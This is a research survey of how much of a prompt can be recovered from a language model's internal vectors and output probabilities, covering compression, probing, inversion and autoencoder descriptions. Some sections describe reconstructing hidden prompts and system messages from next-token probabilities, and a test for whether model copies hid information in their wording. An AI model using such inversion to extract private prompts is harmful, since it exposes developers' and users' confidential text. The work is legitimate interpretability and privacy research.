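Kuratov and colleagues obtained the figure of 1,568 tokens by giving the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, so a mistake could not spread. When Tarasov and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B write the text on its own, average accuracy fell from 99.96 to about 40 per cent, because an early mistake disrupts everything after it. They then changed the search so that it lengthens the text one token at a time and continues only once the model has reproduced everything so far. With this method the model wrote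 an average of 1,438 tokens without error, so the original figure is only slightly too high for exact recovery.

### Why a crammed vector is not a final-position vector

These vectors come from thousands of rounds of search, and the model receives them as input. A final-position vector comes from one forward pass and is not adjusted afterwards to make the prompt recoverable. So the experiments show that a suitable vector exists, but not that a model would compute one from a prompt.

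The two vectors are also processed differently. A vector at the input passes through every layer, while the last layer's final-position vector only goes through the unembedding. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly, and found that capacity depends on both the vector and the layers that process it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 97 tokens from a vector with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four, and 1,438 with all 32.

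A crammed vector is also a poor summary of its text. Tarasov and colleagues placed such vectors in front of the original text and tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of picking the most plausible continuation. Accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent, even though the model could still read the original text. On exam questions that required a written answer, accuracy dropped to almost zero, whereas a random vector did little harm. When the researchers blocked attention to the crammed vector in the first several layers, HellaSwag accuracy recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The vector seems to push the model towards reciting the text, and in doing so to disrupt its other abilities.

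Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for a vector that makes the model reproduce a given text, starting from different points. The resulting vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, and averaging two that worked gave a vector that produced errors. A model would have difficulty learning to use such scattered vectors as descriptions of what a text is about.

A vector from a single forward pass holds far fewer recoverable tokens. *ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) trained Pythia-410M to produce a final-position vector from which a second model could write out the text backwards from the last token. The second model recovered 70 per cent of 8-token passages perfectly, 45 per cent of 16-token passages and 2 per cent of 32-token passages. It recovered no passages of 64 tokens or more perfectly, and on those it got about eight tokens right, on average, before its first mistake.

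Kuratov and colleagues' search reached 96 tokens with the same model and a vector of the same size, 1,024 numbers. The comparison is inexact because the search used Pythia to decode the vector, while Li used a smaller model. Still, the gap is about tenfold, and Li had trained the vector specifically to hold text, which ordinary training doesn't do.

### Models trained to compress

Long prompts take up memory and computing time, so developers have reason to compress them. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) tested an early approach, the gist token, on LLaMA-7B, an older model from Meta. They inserted an extra token after an instruction such as "Translate this to French" and blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction, so anything the model needed from it had to pass through the gist token. They fine-tuned the model on about 130,000 examples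 to teach it to use the token this way.

One gist token could replace instructions with an average length of 26 tokens. Human judges preferred the gist model's answers 52 per cent of the time over those of a model given the full instruction. Ten gist tokens were no better than one. However, the compression could lose exact wording. When one instruction listed news categories to choose from, including "Arts & Culture", a gist version of another model, FLAN-T5, answered "Culture".

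Lack of space can hardly explain this, since even 26 arbitrary tokens need fewer than 450 bits. A gist token also provides much more than one vector, because later tokens attend to its keys and values at every layer. In LLaMA-7B, these keys and values contain 262,144 numbers, 64 times as many as the final-position vector. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that at extreme compression ratios, keys and values preserve more than vectors supplied at the input.

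*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) develops Latent Context Language Models, which compress text into many input vectors rather than one. An encoder with 0.6 billion parameters processes the text in windows of 1,024 tokens and averages its last-layer vectors over every 4, 8 or 16 tokens, depending on the version. A small adapter network converts each average to the vector size used by the decoder, a model with 4 billion parameters, which reads the results in place of the text. At a ratio of 1:16, a 1,024-token window becomes 64 vectors.

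Li and colleagues trained each version on nearly 400 billion tokens, using 128 accelerator chips for the main pre-training. They first trained the adapter alone, then added the encoder and finally the decoder. Training all three together from the start had worked less well.

The scores below are percentages. RULER is a set of artificial tests in which the model has to find or track details in a long text. LongHealth consists of questions about patient records, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

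| Test | Full text | 1:4 | 1:8 | 1:16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 94.5 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 77.0 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 93.5 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| LongHealth | 76.8 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 81.3 |

The losses are small at 1:4, but at 1:16 they depend heavily on how much exact detail the task needs. Scores for summarising meetings and news articles hardly changed, while one code-completion score fell from 62 to 38. In the 4,000-token RULER tests, the model still found a number hidden in a collection of essays 90 per cent of the time. It found a long random identifier only 58 per cent of the time, compared with almost 100 per cent when it had the full text.

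We would expect this from the cross-entropy limit, because a random identifier takes many bits to encode and no model can guess the missing parts. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) found a similar pattern in models with gist tokens, which tended to keep details that fitted the theme of the text and lose unexpected ones. They sometimes reproduced the beginning of a long string but not the rest. Li and colleagues' model can get around the problem by calling a tool that returns the original text of a compressed segment, which substantially improved its scores on the search tests.

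The training objective matters as much as the compression ratio. In early experiments, Li and colleagues trained their system only to repeat the compressed text. It learned to do so almost perfectly but could not perform any other task, much like a model reading a crammed vector. When they trained it only to predict what comes next, it could use the compressed text but often lost exact strings, so they trained the final version on both objectives.

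### What this suggests about ordinary models

Prompt compression systems that work well need special training and, at the ratios Li and colleagues tested, one vector for every 4 to 16 tokens. If an ordinary model's final-position vector already held the whole prompt in a usable form, a developer could simply run the model over a document once, save that vector and supply it later in place of the document. Some compressors fit up to 510 tokens into one vector, but *FlexComp* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind need a separately trained model for each ratio.

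Ordinary training also gives a model little reason to compress the whole prompt into one vector, because later tokens can still attend to the earlier text. Mu and colleagues had to block that attention to make their model compress the prompt.

All this makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that ordinary final-position vectors are complete, usable summaries of long prompts. Part of the training improves the decoder rather than the compressor. A decoder that has only received token embeddings may fail to use a vector from elsewhere even if the information is in it. In Li's experiments with ReconSpan, a version of Llama-3-8B that read sequences of compressed vectors could name the last word of a passage 10 per cent of the time. After training on this task, it could do so 20 per cent of the time with the same vectors, so they contained more information than it could extract at first.

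The compressors' task is also harder than the final-position vector's, since their output must support answers to any question that might follow, while the final-position vector has to support only one prediction. Even without training in compression, ordinary forward passes produce some vectors that carry information a model can use in another prompt, such as task vectors, which indicate which task to perform.

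## Recovering a prompt's exact words

Unlike crammed vectors and gist tokens, an ordinary final-position vector isn't made specifically to hold text. To find out how much wording it retains, researchers run the unmodified model on a text and train a second program, a reader, to reconstruct the text from what the model computed.

They can do this at any position, because the vector at "order" in "refund order please" is the same one the model would compute if the prompt ended there.

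### Naming nearby tokens

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe is a single matrix that turns a residual stream vector into a score for every vocabulary item, and the highest-scoring item is its answer. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each of five targets: the current token, the next token, and the tokens one, two and three places back.

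On ordinary text, the probes for the current and previous tokens become gradually less accurate from layer to layer, while the probe for the next token becomes more accurate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani) reports a similar decline in 25 models. A word's identity was easy to read in early layers and harder in later ones, but its inflection, such as tense or number, remained readable throughout.

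Probe accuracy declines much more steeply at the end of a name or a long word. Feucht and colleagues tested their Llama-2-7b probes on 5,063 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. At the last token of a subject such as "Star Wars", accuracy fell sharply within the first several layers, both for the preceding token "Star" and for "Wars" itself. It fell far less at the earlier tokens of a subject. When the subject was a single token, the probes identified the preceding token almost 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy also fell sharply at the last token of long words such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

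Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, and suggest that early layers overwrite the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. Based on twelve models from eight families, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a possible mechanism in which attention brings a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding. In these models, a linear reader can detect the resulting word in early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also finds that a representation of the whole word emerges at its last token.

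If this is right, the vector at "Wars" still identifies Star Wars, and a decoder that has learned the name could recover both tokens. The probes had little chance to learn to do this, because their training text had only 428,000 tokens and didn't contain most of the test sequences. They could therefore find "Star" only if the model stored it in the same general format as any other previous token. Erasure shows that this format disappears, but it doesn't show that the word is lost.

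The drop in accuracy is also an imperfect sign that a model treats several tokens as a unit. Feucht and colleagues used it to search Wikipedia articles for such units. About 45 per cent of the sequences they found in Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names. In Llama-3-8b only 5 per cent were, although some of the other Llama-3-8b sequences were stock phrases such as "thank you for your understanding".

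### Writing out the text from one vector

A stronger reader can use its knowledge of language. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network, the adapter, on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to convert one last-token vector into input vectors for a second language model, which then writes out the text. The second model was left unchanged. The adapter produces one input vector for each token of the original, so the second model also receives the text's length.

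They scored the results with ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words, or pairs of neighbouring words, the original and the reconstruction share. These are the scores for vectors from a middle layer:

| Length (tokens) | Model | Shared words | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 |
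| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 |

At 16 tokens, the reader recovers roughly half the words. For a passage that began "Rob James may refer to", it produced "Mark Jones may refer to", keeping the sentence structure but getting the name wrong.

The score for single words stops falling at 128 tokens, where it is 30 per cent, probably because even unrelated English passages of that length share many common words, such as "the" and "of". Word pairs are less likely to match by chance, and their score is close to zero, so the vector probably doesn't keep 30 per cent of any long text.

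The best layer depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the word score peaks at 0.48 around layers 10 to 15 of 32 and drops to 0.40 by layer 30, which fits the decline seen with the linear probes. For Gemma-7B, it peaks at 0.64 in layer 26 of 28.

### Reconstructing a prompt from next-token probabilities

A company that offers a language model as a service usually keeps the model's internal vectors private but may reveal next-token probabilities. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the prompt from these probabilities alone.

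They first tested whether old words leave any trace in the probabilities. In 100 Wikipedia passages, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared Llama-2 7B's probabilities at later positions. The probabilities of likely tokens differed less as the distance from the changed word grew. But when they compared the probabilities bit by bit, many bits still differed up to 100 tokens later, mostly in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. The two prompts therefore still produce different probabilities, but the changed word may not be recoverable from them.

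To reconstruct prompts, they gave the model a prompt and recorded the probability it gave each of the 32,000 items in its vocabulary. They cut this list into 42 pieces, converted each piece into an input vector, and fed the pieces to T5-base, an older language model with 222 million parameters. They trained T5 to write out the prompt, using 2.33 million instructions of up to 64 tokens each.

When tested on instructions held back from training, the reader exactly recovered 27 per cent of the prompts to Llama-2 7B and 23 per cent of those to the chat version. For the base model, the reader's token F1, which measures overlap in individual tokens, was 78 out of 100. Its BLEU score, which also counts matching sequences of words, was 59. These averages cover prompts of all lengths up to the limit, so the Wikipedia experiments are better evidence of how recovery falls with length.

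Exact recovery depends heavily on the kind of prompt. The reader recovered 10.5 per cent of requests for code exactly, and only 6.3 per cent of a set of conversational prompts from Anthropic. The conversational prompts averaged 18 tokens, but the reader's reconstructions averaged 40.

Personal names and numbers were the hardest to recover. When Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into prompts, their inversion model got the country right 87 per cent of the time in one test set, but the first name only 6 per cent, the surname 1.4 per cent and the year 1 per cent. The model reconstructed an arithmetic problem about someone called Qahtani buying bread as one about Sally buying sweets and crisps.

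Much of the usable information was in the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never produce. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the 1,000 most likely tokens held 98 per cent of the probability on average, but a reader given only those scored 21 on BLEU, compared with 38.5 for the full list. A reader can therefore recover extra detail about the prompt that has very little influence on the next token.

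### Why more steps of output help

The next-token probabilities contain as much information as the last layer's final-position vector. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, give a proof of this. Write h for the vector after the final rescaling, and wᵢ for the row of the unembedding that belongs to token i. Softmax makes the logarithm of each probability

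log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − c

where c is the same for every token. Subtracting the value for one reference token r removes c:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

Each such difference gives a linear equation in the entries of h. If h has 4,096 entries, 4,096 independent equations are enough to solve for it. An outsider who doesn't know the unembedding can't solve them, but the differences are still a re-encoded copy of h, so a reader model can be trained on them.

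The compact form made room for more data. Nazir and colleagues let the model write its answer and gave the reader the compressed probabilities from every step. The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that the reader recovered exactly:

| Steps in training | Steps in the test | General instructions | Requests for code | Conversational prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
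| 16 | 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

At each step, the model attends to the prompt again and produces a new final-position vector. Nazir and colleagues found that models tend to restate their prompts as they answer, and that details from later in the prompt may not appear until later in the answer. Base models, which have had no chat training, often repeat the prompt word for word, while chat models paraphrase it. In one example, the reader recovered "afraid" from the prompt only after the model had written "fear". The reader also recovered "felt", which had no close counterpart in the answer.

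Some of the gain therefore comes from the words of the answer, but these words alone are less informative than the probabilities. O2P, an earlier method that uses only the text of about 64 answers per prompt, recovered 21 per cent of the general instructions. The reader given 16 steps of probabilities from a single answer recovered almost twice as many.

System messages, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, were much harder to recover. Token F1 was 38 and 34 on two collections, compared with 89 for general instructions. Nazir and colleagues think this is because developers train chat models not to reveal such messages.

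The improvement shows that the model's later vectors make more of the prompt readable than the first one does. It doesn't prove that the first vector lacked the missing words, which may have been there in a form the reader could not use.

### Recovering one token per position

Recovery is far more successful when the reader has a vector for every position. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used the last-layer vectors of GPT-2 small, and searched for each token in turn:

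1. They start with an arbitrary input vector at the current position, with the tokens already recovered in front of it.
2. Gradient descent adjusts this input vector until the model's output at that position matches the observed vector.
3. They list the real tokens whose embeddings lie nearest to the adjusted vector, run the model on each, and keep the first one that reproduces the observed vector.

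With up to 2,000 candidates per position, they recovered 66.9 per cent of 450 ten-token web texts exactly. With twice as many rounds of gradient descent and up to 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 texts. Ten thousand tokens is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the last step begins to resemble trying every token. SipIt, the method from the injectivity paper, checks real tokens during the search instead of only at the end. When they compared the two methods on 100 texts, SipIt recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token instead of about 30.

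The search failed mostly on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens, so a slight error in step 2 leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits have more distinctive embeddings and were much easier to recover. By contrast, the readers that wrote out whole prompts filled in common words from the patterns of English but got the names wrong. The words a method fails to recover can therefore depend more on the method than on the vectors.

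A mistake is easy to detect in this setting. The model reproduces the observed vector almost perfectly after a correct token, but after a wrong one the error jumps and stays high for the rest of the text. By the end, the accumulated errors for correct and incorrect texts differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

As with SipIt, each vector only has to reveal its own token, so high scores here say little about the final position by itself. The table lists the methods by what the reader receives:

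| What the reader receives | Method | Tested on | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | Feucht and colleagues | Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b | Individual nearby tokens, with a sharp drop at the end of names |
| One vector | Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 16-token passages | About half the words |
| One distribution | Morris and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, instructions of up to 64 tokens | 27% exact |
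| Several distributions | Nazir and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, instructions, 64 steps | 51% exact |
| Vectors at all positions | Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 small, 10-token texts | 67 to 97.5% exact |
| Vectors at all positions | SipIt, by Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 10-token texts | 100% exact |

The rows differ in models, texts and lengths, so they aren't directly comparable. Instructions, for example, tend to follow familiar patterns, so they are easier to guess than encyclopedia text.

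### What a failed reading shows

Like probe scores, these results are only lower bounds, and they can depend considerably on the strength of the reader. In Morris and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, enlarging the reader from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8. The input format also mattered. BLEU fell to 29.9 when the reader received the model's raw scores instead of its log probabilities, even though the probabilities can be calculated from the raw scores.

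A reader may also recover less of a prompt because it was trained on a different model. When Nazir and colleagues applied a reader trained on the 7B version of Llama 2 to the 13B version, token F1 on general instructions dropped from 84 to 47. The larger model's probabilities surely don't contain that much less information about the prompt.

A reader trained on likely prompts can seem to extract more wording from the vector than it does. If the prompt is one of 1,000 common questions that the reader can already reproduce, the reader needs only about 10 bits from the vector to pick the right one, however long the question is. Morris and colleagues' reader recovered "What are the benefits of practicing mindfulness meditation?" exactly, but it turned a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship into one about a "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program". The second result is probably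 the better guide to how much exact wording the reader extracted.

Zhao and colleagues tested for this by training a reader on vectors paired with unrelated passages. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share, was 0.08, compared with 0.47 for correct pairs. So knowledge of Wikipedia alone cannot explain the results, though a reader can still use that knowledge to fill many gaps once it has the topic from the vector. Zhao and colleagues also trained Vec2Text, an older type of reader, on the same kind of vectors. Given the vector for a sentence about the actor Phil LaMarr, it wrote about a David A. Smith with a different date of birth. The output still scored 0.43 on token F1 because so many biographies of actors start the same way.

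This dependence shows up on unfamiliar text. When the same two readers, trained only on Wikipedia, were tested on vectors for short medical summaries, Vec2Text's word score for Mistral-7B fell from 0.38 to 0.14. For a summary about a woman with heavy periods and fatigue, it wrote "He was born in New York City and died in New York City". The reader by Zhao and colleagues fell only from 0.41 to 0.37 and usually kept the medical context, although it invented some details. Someone who tried only Vec2Text might have concluded that the vectors contained almost nothing about the patients.

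Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, try to keep all outside knowledge out of the reader. They work from the written answer alone and train a new model from scratch to predict text backwards, at first using only text generated by the target model. Some outside knowledge still gets in, because the generated text reflects the target model's own probabilities and a final round of training uses real prompts. Since many prompts can lead to the same answer, they accept any prompt that makes the target model respond in a similar way, rather than requiring the exact words.

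Checking each guess against the model would be more convincing. If a guessed prompt produces the observed final-position vector to within rounding error, it is almost certainly correct, at least for ordinary prompts, however the reader came up with it. The hard part is using a mismatch to find a better guess. Morris and colleagues trained a second model to revise guesses by comparing the probabilities they produced with the target. After five rounds, BLEU fell slightly, from 58.7 to 56.4. Zhao and colleagues gave Vec2Text 50 rounds of correction and saw no consistent gain either.

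Repeated failures by different and increasingly strong readers are therefore some evidence that exact wording is hard to extract from one vector, especially for long prompts. They are weaker evidence about what the model itself can do, because vectors in the middle layers pass through the rest of the network, which had far more training than any of these readers and may be able to use information that the readers cannot extract.

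## Recovering a prompt's meaning, style and likely continuation

Readers trained to recover a prompt's exact words often got the topic right and the names wrong. This is unsurprising, because training improves a model's predictions of text, and keeping information about words that no longer affect any prediction doesn't make those predictions better. A model can treat two prompts alike without predicting worse if they have the same likely continuations, but it will eventually predict badly if the continuations differ, even far ahead.

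This is an argument for keeping a summary of whatever helps predict the future. It doesn't settle where the summary has to be, because a Transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. Only experiments can show how much of the summary forms at the last position.

### What an ideal predictor remembers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used text so simple that they could calculate the best possible summary. They generated it with a hidden Markov model, a machine with a few internal states that outputs a token each time it moves from one state to the next. In their introductory example, the machine outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again.

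Someone who starts reading in the middle sees only digits and has to work out where in the cycle the machine is. The best they can do is keep a probability for each of the three states. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. Each new digit changes it by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a state = chance that the machine wrote this digit and moved to that state / total chance of this digit

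At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1. Either the machine was due to write the fixed 1 (1/3 × 1 = 1/3), or it was due to write a random digit that happened to be 1 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The total is 1/2, so the two cases now have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. In the first case a random digit comes next, and in the second a fixed 0. Further digits work the same way:

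| Digits seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "10" and after "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If that digit is 0, though, the one after it is certainly 1 in the first case and certainly 0 in the second. A predictor that merged the two cases because they agree on the next digit would therefore make errors one step later. It could still discard all the earlier random digits without any loss when a text ends in "01", because every such text leads to the same belief state.

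Shai and colleagues trained small Transformers on two more complicated processes and looked for the belief states in the residual stream. The first process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64 numbers of the final layer's vector reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal came from the vectors and not from the fitting.

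The second process writes two random digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. This time no single layer represented the belief states well, not even the final one, but all the layers at one position taken together did. Distances between the recovered belief states closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but only loosely matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

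Shai and colleagues explain that a model can drop distinctions before the unembedding if they don't affect the next token. Later positions can still read those distinctions from the lower layers through the cache. So even a model that keeps a good summary of how the text may continue need not hold it in the last layer's final-position vector.

These processes have three to five states and two or three possible tokens. For natural language, the full set of belief states would need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so Shai and colleagues expect a large model to hold a compressed version at best. Their linear maps show that the belief states can be decoded, but the researchers did not test whether the models use these states to update predictions.

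### Later tokens and the next paragraph

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test on a real language model. It measured how well one vector from GPT-J-6B, an open model, predicts tokens beyond the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". Pal and colleagues took the vector at "in", placed it at the end of an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model would still follow "New" with "York".

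The unrelated prompt worked best when it consisted of ten vectors trained for this purpose. With these, the model's predictions matched the original ones more than 48 per cent of the time at the best layers. A baseline that predicts each token from the one before it reached 20.1 per cent. Accuracy peaked at layer 14 of 28.

The test conditions favoured high accuracy. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which leaves out much of the less predictable text. The second run also received the tokens in between, so it didn't have to produce "New" from the vector before it could predict "York". Accuracy was 95 per cent where GPT-J was at least 90 per cent confident of its next token, but only 26 per cent where its confidence was below 30 per cent.

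Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode a whole paragraph before the model had written it. They had Llama-3.2-3B write about a million short texts and recorded the residual stream at the blank lines between paragraphs. They tried two methods. In the first, they gave the same model a prompt that was empty except for a blank line, inserted the recorded vectors from all layers there, and let the model continue writing. In the second, they used a linear map to convert the vectors into the input format of SONAR, a separate system that turns a vector of 1,024 numbers into text.

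They compared the results with the paragraph the model actually wrote. The first score below measures similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. For the other two, a language model judged whether the subjects were at least related and whether the paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts.

| Source of the paragraph | Similarity | Related subject | Shared details |
|---|---|---|---|
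| Same model, empty prompt | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Same model, whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Given an empty prompt and no vectors, the model scored 0.20 and wrote about a related subject 4 per cent of the time. Given the first five tokens of the real paragraph instead, it scored 0.50 and shared details with that paragraph 17 per cent of the time. One position therefore reveals about as much of the coming paragraph as the paragraph's first five tokens do. Attempts to decode an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt worked less well. The general subject was often right, but few details were.

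Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a powerful reader might infer a plan that the vector does not contain. Neighbouring paragraphs usually share a subject, so a reader that recovers only the topic of the text so far could write a plausible next paragraph.

Another of their experiments helps to rule this out. They had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture, and decoded the positions around the break. The decoded text's similarity to the second paragraph, averaged over 20 pairs of topics, was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. The text just before the break was about something else, so the vectors at the break must contain something about the new topic.

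In a related experiment, the prompt named both topics at the start. If the prompts here did too, the low figure before the break shows that little about the second topic could be read at the current position until the model was about to write about it, even though the topic was in the cache the whole time.

### Telling novels apart

The readers in these experiments are language models or contain one, so they can fill gaps with plausible text, which a simple classifier can't do. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, cut novels into pieces of equal length, ran each piece through Llama-3.2-1B and kept only the last token's vector. The pieces could end anywhere, even mid-word.

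With pieces of about 64 tokens, a linear classifier could tell George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did poorly on vectors from the first layers, where attention had not yet brought in much of the earlier text. A small neural network sorted 128-token pieces from 13 books by book with an overall accuracy of 75 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing.

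Sarfati and colleagues believe that the vectors encode an author's style. Their best evidence is that the network mixed up books by the same author more often than books by different authors. The rates were 44.8 and 2.1 per cent for Woolf, but the gap was much smaller for Herman Melville, at 6.6 and 2.1 per cent. They also had two versions of GPT write fiction on the same six topics, and a linear classifier could tell the two apart.

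If this is style, it depends little on word order. When the researchers shuffled the individual tokens of each piece, accuracy for Eliot and Woolf was still 97 per cent. Vocabulary must therefore account for much of the result, and it includes characters' names, which recur throughout a book. Shared names can't explain why two Woolf novels look alike, though. A test with translations also suggests that something more general is involved. A classifier trained to separate Gustave Flaubert from Victor Hugo in French was 79 per cent accurate in French and 82 per cent on English translations, although many names survive translation.

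A linear classifier contains no knowledge of literature, so the information behind its correct answers about an excerpt must come from the vector. But picking one book out of 13 takes less than 4 bits, while specifying a single arbitrary token takes about 17. A vector could therefore support this kind of classification perfectly and still retain almost none of the excerpt's wording.

### Turning a vector into a description

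A classifier can only find what its designers thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a more open-ended method at Anthropic. It translates a vector into English and checks the translation by converting it back:

1. The researchers record a vector from the target model, usually about two thirds of the way through its layers, and scale it to length 1.
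2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives the vector in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed request to describe it. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the vector came from, reads only this description and computes a vector from it.
4. The squared distance between the two vectors is the error. Ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to reduce it. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, which earns a higher reward the smaller the error is.

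The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The verbaliser had never received such a vector as input, and at first it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on pairs of vectors and summaries. To make the pairs, they cut texts off at random points, recorded the last token's vector, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to that point. This training brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting style kept the descriptions in ordinary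 English.

For the warm start, the researchers asked Claude for the four or five features of the text that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbaliser began by imitating these answers, which is part of the reason its finished descriptions so often cover genre, structure and expected continuations. The form of the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the vectors themselves are organised around upcoming text.

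The two copies might also have learned to pass hidden information through the wording. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or changed the order of the passages. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

### A rhyme planned at a line break

One of the paper's case studies concerns planning. Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 selects a rhyme before it begins the line that ends with that rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

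They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own vector at the line break. About half the time, the model rhymed with the new words, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were garbled. When the researchers instead replaced the model's vector with the reconstruction of the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme, although the same procedure worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

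This shows that changing the vector at one position can change a word several tokens later. It is weaker evidence that the original vector contained a plan to write "rabbit", because a push towards "mouse" might make that word more likely in any sentence.

A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting difference at one token of the system prompt. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit didn't introduce a particular number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

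### Right themes, invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the method on ordinary texts and had another Claude model extract and check each claim about the text. Claims about themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage did not mention.

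Readers designed to recover exact wording made the same kind of mistake, and its cause is just as uncertain here. The vector may encode little more than the topic, Korean court history, or it may contain the right detail in a form that the verbaliser can't read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to separate true claims in the descriptions from false ones. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim did more harm if the claim was related to the text. But the differences were noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

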